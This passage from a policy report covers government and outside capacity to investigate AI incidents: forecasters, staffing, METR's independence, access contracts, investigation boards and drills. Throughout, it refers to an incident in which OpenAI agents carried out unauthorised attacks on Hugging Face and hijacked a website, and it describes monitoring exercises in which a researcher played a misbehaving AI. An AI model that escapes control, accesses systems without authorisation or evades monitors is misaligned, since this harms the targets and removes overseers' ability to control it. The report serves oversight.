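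IST supports the indicators with evidence that each behaviour occurs. Validating the levels would require showing that higher levels are followed by worse events more often than lower ones. Nobody can yet test this for Level 5, because no such event has happened. Researchers could start with smaller outcomes by giving several people the records of past incidents up to a certain date and asking each person to assign a level. They could then check how often the raters agree and whether the cases they rated higher got worse afterwards. OpenAI's observations from May and June 2026 would make a good case if the raters did not recognise it.

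Until somebody does this, a rise in the level is a reason to look more closely but weak grounds for an expensive step such as a national shutdown of AI services.

### Who could answer within hours

Several organisations forecast all the time, though most of their work runs on a schedule of weeks or months. The speeds in the table are estimates.

| Organisation | Regular work | Likely speed in an incident |
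|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Public questions, bot tournaments and a professional team | Minutes for bots, hours or days for people |
| Forecasting Research Institute | ForecastBench and LEAP, a panel that forecasts AI progress | Slow for the panel, since it answers planned surveys |
| Epoch AI | Trends in capability, computing power and the lag of open models | Same day for an existing trend, but no tracking of live incidents |
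| Sentinel | Regular review of world news for signs of a global catastrophe, with probabilities | Hours, since its founders intended it for emergencies |
| Government teams | Internal tournaments such as Britain's Cosmic Bazaar, which began in 2020 | Hours or days, with access to secret information |

Bots are the quickest forecasters. Metaculus runs major AI models on most of its open questions, and holds a small bot tournament every two weeks and a larger one every four months, according to its *FutureEval*. The same software could answer a new question about an incident almost immediately. In the summer of 2026, a few leading superforecasters doubted that they could still beat the best bots, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

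Somebody still has to write questions specific enough to score, such as "Will a third company confirm unauthorised access by these agents before noon on Friday?" rather than "Will this get worse?" An agency could draft a few dozen such questions in advance, leaving blanks for the names and dates, and ask both bots and people to answer them every few hours. It could then score each round of answers, as the Covid hub did, and drop the forecasters who did badly.

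A forecasting bot's speed will not make up for missing evidence. On the night of 11 July 2026, no public news reports mentioned the attack on Hugging Face. A bot with access to OpenAI's transcripts and message board might have usefully forecast where the agents would go next, but it would have had to run on computers OpenAI trusted, under an agreement that did not yet exist.

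## Staff, legal access and exercises

Forecasting bots and log-search software are available at any hour, but a team also needs people who know how to use them and have permission to see the evidence. To start work the night a crisis begins, the team needs a staff roster, security clearances, signed contracts, computing power, money and a right to enter the company concerned. Extra money during an emergency does little to speed up most of these.

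Even a small team needs more people than it has on call at any one time. A government that wanted five specialists always on call, one each for logs, model testing, forensics, forecasting and law, would have to employ 20 people if nobody was on call more than one week in four. At an assumed $400,000 a year each, including overheads, they would cost $8 million a year, excluding computing power. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators $400,000 worth of model use, which would have taken about 4% of CAISI's budget this year to buy.

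### Bringing in outside experts

A government can also borrow people when it needs them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity* examines how the United States could do this and describes seven AI-related national security crises that could plausibly happen within two to five years. They include AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure, use of a model to design biological agents, and a failure in a military system that accidentally escalates a conflict.

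Days would matter in an AI crisis, but federal hiring typically takes months. The institute found some capable federal teams, but they were often small, overextended and short of the mix of skills needed for a crisis spanning several fields. An outbreak of an AI-designed virus, for instance, would require virologists and people who can test the AI model involved, all cleared to see the same classified information. Most people with AI security expertise work outside government, in companies, universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres.

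The government already has several ways to bring in outsiders for a short time. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and some nonprofits. Agencies can also appoint temporary experts and consultants, or use Schedule A, an exemption from the usual competitive hiring process. The institute thinks these routes could work in principle but are too slow because of paperwork, clearances and conflict-of-interest rules.

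It proposes a National AI Reserve Corps, a pool of experts from different sectors with clearances already in place, whom the government could activate in a crisis. It also recommends "zero-hour" contracts, which settle terms in advance so that work can start as soon as the government calls. Its other recommendations are to count the experts agencies already have, make it easier to hire from the private sector, speed up clearances and train recruiters to hire technical staff.

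A reserve would remove much of the waiting, but its membership list would overstate how many people could work on a given incident. Suppose it has 100 members, and four AI companies employ 15 of them each. An incident at one of those companies would rule out its own 15 employees. If the company also refused to share its secrets with competitors, another 45 would be excluded, leaving 40. The government could work out these exclusions when it recruits members, so that nobody has to argue about them during an incident.

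### What Washington has in late 2026

Federal agencies now have more to assess. On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered them to evaluate advanced models for hacking ability before release, with developers granting up to 30 days of early access, according to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. This should help in an emergency involving a model that agencies have already tested, because they will have earlier scores for comparison and contacts at the company. It would have helped less with the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of it.

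The number of experts does not seem to have kept pace. Federal News Network's *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (late October 2026) calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise immediately. It is an opinion piece, but CISA's long period without a permanent head and the empty seats on the cyber review board support its argument.

### METR's money and people

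METR does some of the work that a government team might otherwise do. It says the roughly $71 million in commitments it announced in August 2026 will pay for incident investigations, risk assessments and tests of companies' monitoring, among other work. Its supporters include foundations, individual donors and Britain's AISI, and it earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. It does accept large amounts of free model use from AI companies.

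Staff now seem scarcer than money. METR reported in June that strong interest from candidates had helped it hire researchers from leading PhD programmes and an experienced chief operating officer. But it has only about 35 employees, and its website lists 25 as technical staff. One of those 25 is Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the Hugging Face investigation as chief scientist of Redwood Research, so METR's hiring does not always increase the number of outside investigators.

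Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. If OpenAI, Google and Meta each wanted a team of the same size, the four teams would need 24 people, nearly as many as METR's whole technical staff. Few would be left to investigate an incident at a fifth company or update the tests all the teams use.

### The dispute over independence

OpenAI chose the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, agreed on the questions with them and could redact their report. A political dispute over whether this counts as an independent investigation arose within weeks.

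In a letter to OpenAI on 9 September, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited a New York Times report that the company "dictated the terms of the audit" and allowed data from only a single week. The agreed period was longer, but almost all the data did come from one week. The letter also cited nearly 20,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had written over several weeks on a hijacked German website. Other researchers had found these posts using public evidence. The official outside investigation could not cover this related episode because the hijacking began in May, before the period OpenAI let the investigators examine.

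Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry the same week, complained that OpenAI's own report "redacted many important details". Axios described the outside investigation as incomplete and limited in scope. Representative Casar's office complained that OpenAI had answered his request for logs by referring him to the company's blog post, a conference talk and the work of METR and Redwood, without providing the logs. A company can thus respond to an official's request for evidence by pointing to a voluntary investigation, on terms it helped set, instead of providing the evidence.

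In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) questions METR's independence. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also counts free model use as payment, and traces $10 million of METR's recent funding through a RAND programme to a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that anyone intended the money to reach METR that way.

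METR says it discloses any conflicts of interest that it cannot remove. It defends accepting restrictive terms on the grounds that early voluntary access produces knowledge that would otherwise be unavailable, and that stricter terms might deter companies from inviting anyone. The first claim has good evidence behind it. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators corrected OpenAI's explanation of the agents' goals, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, pointed out that no rule had required OpenAI to publish so much detail. The second claim is harder to test because nobody knows which companies would have refused stricter terms.

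METR has also published conclusions that a company probably did not want. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. This is some evidence against capture. The critics have a stronger argument about which investigations happen, because a company that expects a bad result can choose not to invite METR, and candid reports on the companies that do invite it cannot correct for that.

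### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trained models as well as the finished products. Amodei committed Anthropic to providing this access whether or not others followed, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

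Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees have company equipment, desks and the use of internal tools. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting company Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and must not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR relies on free model use, so it is debatable whether it fully meets the condition on dependence.

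The first results from METR's closer access came on 5 November. They cover how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and what risks that creates, but do not explain the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in the autumn. Anthropic made extensive redactions, which it said were aimed at confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

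Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under a much more restrictive agreement, which let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal report, whereas the November team had seen extensive private data. Investigators with closer access see more of what a company wants to keep secret, so closer access can make an investigation better informed without telling the public much more.

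In an emergency, the redactions could matter more than they did in November. A finding about how an agent escaped might help competitors but also help a government decide whom to warn. One remedy is to agree in advance on a named official with the right clearance who can read the unredacted report the day investigators finish it. The company could then negotiate over the public version without delaying the warning.

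SE Gyges rejects the comparison with banks because bank supervisors work for the government, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. The objection is correct, and it would matter most after a serious incident, when the company would have the most to lose.

### Invitation, contract or legal power

| Route | Example | Advantage | Weakness in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invitation | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Can give deep access to records and staff | The company decides whether, when and on what terms |
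| Agreement made in advance | CAISI's testing agreements, METR at Anthropic | Settles much of the negotiation beforehand | A company may never sign, or may leave |
| Legal power | EU AI Office, congressional subpoenas | Works without the company's consent | Disputes take time, and the people with the power may lack technical staff |

In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an early statement about its work, METR called for outside evaluators to have formal arrangements and access commitments, and said it did not yet have any.

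An access contract gives investigators little security if the company can cancel it on the day of an incident. The contract could instead require three months' public notice of cancellation, and oblige the company to preserve records and admit a team within 24 hours of any event on an agreed list. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, AI companies have pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, which could give the government an opening to ask for such terms.

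The contract also has to bind the investigators, because anyone who holds a company's secrets becomes a target for thieves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a code name. METR reported two security incidents of its own in August. Attackers had stolen a key for using public models, and later probed METR's public systems. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information. A company could still cite such incidents as a reason to keep investigators out, so a new team would need to arrange its security before asking for access.

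Legal power would solve the problem of companies that refuse access. According to Founders Pledge, the EU AI Office was the first regulator to get such power over the most advanced AI. American officials also have legal powers, but these are spread across different offices. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, and Alabama's attorney general did so in August, but few of these offices employ people who could search a thousand agent transcripts. The three investigators at OpenAI had that expertise but no power to demand the records.

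Compulsion can also limit what investigators learn, because staff facing a subpoena usually speak through lawyers, and a company that expects a lawsuit has reason to hand over only what the order specifies. OpenAI gave METR more data than it had first planned, partly because the investigators could explain what was missing. The best arrangement is probably cooperation backed by legal powers that investigators rarely have to use.

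### Proposals for an investigation board

Several American bills would add to these powers. Representative Lieu's office's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* describes two that followed the Hugging Face attack. The Kill Switch Act would let federal authorities halt AI models. A separate bill, from six House members of both parties, would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Senator Blumenthal is promoting his own bill for mandatory independent audits. California's legislature has advanced SB 813, which would create a framework for independent verification organisations, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*.

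None of these is quite an investigation board. A kill switch lets an official stop a model but doesn't provide the evidence needed to decide whether to stop it or when to restart it. Auditors check on a schedule whether a company's controls match its claims. They would still be useful in an emergency, because accreditation would create a list of people who already know the company and have permission to see its systems.

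The two bills to replace the Cyber Safety Review Board would create a successor that also covers AI incidents. Without subpoena power, it would depend on companies' goodwill, as METR does. An AI board would also need the authority to order a company, within hours of an incident, to stop deleting records. It should be able to do this before deciding whether to open a full investigation, since the order would be a small burden on the company if the incident turned out to be minor.

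A board could let the company mark trade secrets and dangerous technical details for redaction, but an outsider, such as a judge or an official with a security clearance, would need to settle any dispute. Congress could also keep the board's conclusions out of civil lawsuits, as it does for air crash investigations, which would give companies less reason to fight over the wording. Victims could still sue, but they would have to prove their case from the underlying records.

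### Turning scenarios into a list of functions

Once a government accepts that it needs a team, it has to decide what the team should be able to do. In capability-based planning, long used in defence, planners start from a wide range of possible crises and look for abilities that would be useful in many of them. The more usual method of predicting the likeliest disasters and preparing for those works badly for AI, because experts disagree so much about it. Mengesha and colleagues adapted capability-based planning for AI in the study that found only one of 13 government capabilities could be improvised.

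The team began with four kinds of crisis: loss of control, dangerous concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each kind they chose three yes-or-no features. For cyberattacks, these were whether somebody intended the harm, whether only a few people had access to the AI, and whether it acted without human approval. Three features give eight combinations, and the team looked for scenarios to fit each one. This stops planners from repeatedly writing the same scenario. An older American planning list had 15 scenarios, 12 of them about terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities also leaned towards terrorism.

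Each capability pairs an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". Raters first judge whether it would help in a given scenario, whether a competent government could do it without preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects from 1 to 3.

The last step is to choose a rule for ranking the capabilities. A "no-regret" capability is one that is useful in many futures and does not backfire:

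*no-regret share = scenarios where it applies, effectiveness is at least 2 and side effects are at most 2 ÷ all scenarios*

In this invented example, the first number in each cell is effectiveness and the second is side effects.

| Capability | Agents escape from a developer | Thieves run a stolen model | Someone designs a virus with AI | No-regret share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a lead agency | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 | 3 of 3 |
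| Read the developer's transcripts | 3, 1 | Does not apply | 2, 1 | 2 of 3 |
| Shut down data centres | 3, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 3 | 0 of 3 |

Shutting down data centres fails the test even where it would stop the incident, because the side effects are so severe. A lead agency ranks first, although it would not decide the outcome of any of the three crises.

The pilot's results followed a similar pattern. Getting government institutions to act and taking joint action with other countries ranked first under nearly every rule. When the team counted only capabilities that would change the course of a crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in about one of the library's 28 scenarios (4%), while containing AI systems already in use qualified in about nine (32%). A government that bought only no-regret capabilities could therefore be well coordinated but unable to change the course of a crisis.

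Most of the other rules produced nearly the same ranking. If that held up with more raters, a government could start preparing before its ministers agreed on how much risk to accept. The team considers its rankings tentative. By design, the method identifies what a government would need, but not what a particular government already has or when it should act. Someone also has to keep the scenarios up to date.

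Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments take two inexpensive steps in the meantime: name a lead institution for each kind of crisis, and check which working relationships they already have with AI companies, their customers and allied regulators. Britain's National Capabilities Assessment is a suitable process for this. In 2026 it covered 23 response capabilities and for the first time included a red team, a group assigned to challenge the findings.

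### Practising before an incident

Gruetzemacher lists several plans from 2025 and 2026 for responding to a loss of control over AI, including one by RAND. In the RAND report, Somani and colleagues identify gaps at each stage, from detection to containment. Governments and companies have not agreed on a set of warning signs, and detection depends mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. Nobody has set clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Ordinary security tools such as firewalls may fail to contain an AI system that has gained control of substantial resources.

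They recommend that developers write escalation procedures and practise them regularly. Published results from such exercises are scarce. In 2024, CISA ran two tabletop exercises in which officials and companies talked through invented AI security incidents. It used the exercises to write a guide to sharing information. The guide includes useful procedures but does not state how long the participants took to work out what was happening.

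METR's tests of company monitoring are probably the closest thing to a scored drill. In the test at Anthropic, a METR researcher played the part of a misbehaving AI. METR found that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Monitors can cover an AI's written reasoning, so a person is an imperfect stand-in for a model. In October, METR and Redwood reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, which also uncovered new weaknesses. Both exercises tested whether an alarm would sound, which is only the first term in the timing model.

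An assessment drill could start with real transcripts in which the organisers have hidden an incident. They would call the duty officer without warning, then record how many hours the team took to get access, to give a first answer and to give a correct one. Because the organisers know what happened, the drill would also measure the error of the team's tools. In later rounds, they could remove one of the logs, make the usual company contact unavailable, or plant no incident to see whether the team still reports one.

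The simplest exercise takes an afternoon. An official calls a company's incident number on a Sunday and asks for one complete transcript from the previous week. If nobody answers, or nobody has the authority to release the transcript, the official has found a delay that more analysis would not have removed.

### Cost, ageing and capture

The obvious objection to a permanent team is that it may spend most of its time waiting. A rough test of whether it is worth the money is:

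*harm it must prevent per incident = yearly cost ÷ serious incidents per year*

The 20-person team described earlier costs $8 million a year. If a serious incident requires it once every two years, the team must prevent $16 million of harm each time to break even. The total loss in the invoice example was between $2 million and $100 million, so the team might or might not pay for itself. With two such incidents a year, it would need to prevent $4 million of harm in each. This calculation counts all salaries as an emergency expense, although the same people could test models and run drills between incidents, as AISI's and METR's staff already do.

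Outdated expertise is a more serious problem. At the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI estimated for hacking tasks, an expert who spends a year away from the field misses about two and a half doublings. Methods also go out of date. According to Senator Blumenthal's office, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "less monitorable" than its earlier models. Reduced monitorability could make it harder to repeat the kind of investigation that worked in August.

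The people with the most current knowledge work for the AI companies, and they have the worst conflicts of interest. Two-year appointments would keep a government team up to date, but some members would be hoping for a job at a company they were investigating. Banning them from joining that company for a year afterwards would reduce the temptation to go easy on it, but would probably also reduce the number of applicants. Staff can also stay current without changing employers by working regularly inside several companies, as METR's staff do, but critics distrust the close relationships this creates.

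Even with the risk of capture, having a team is better than letting the company investigate itself. But that risk is a reason to avoid relying on a single team whose access depends on one company's approval. Governments could pay for a second group to repeat part of an important analysis and require every report to list who chose the investigators, who paid for the computing power and what the company removed.

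Putting the team inside government removes some of these pressures, but it also lets officials dismiss the team. A single memo removed every member of the cyber review board. That memo would not have affected METR's donors or staff, so there is a case for keeping some of the expertise outside government even after Congress or a parliament creates an official board.
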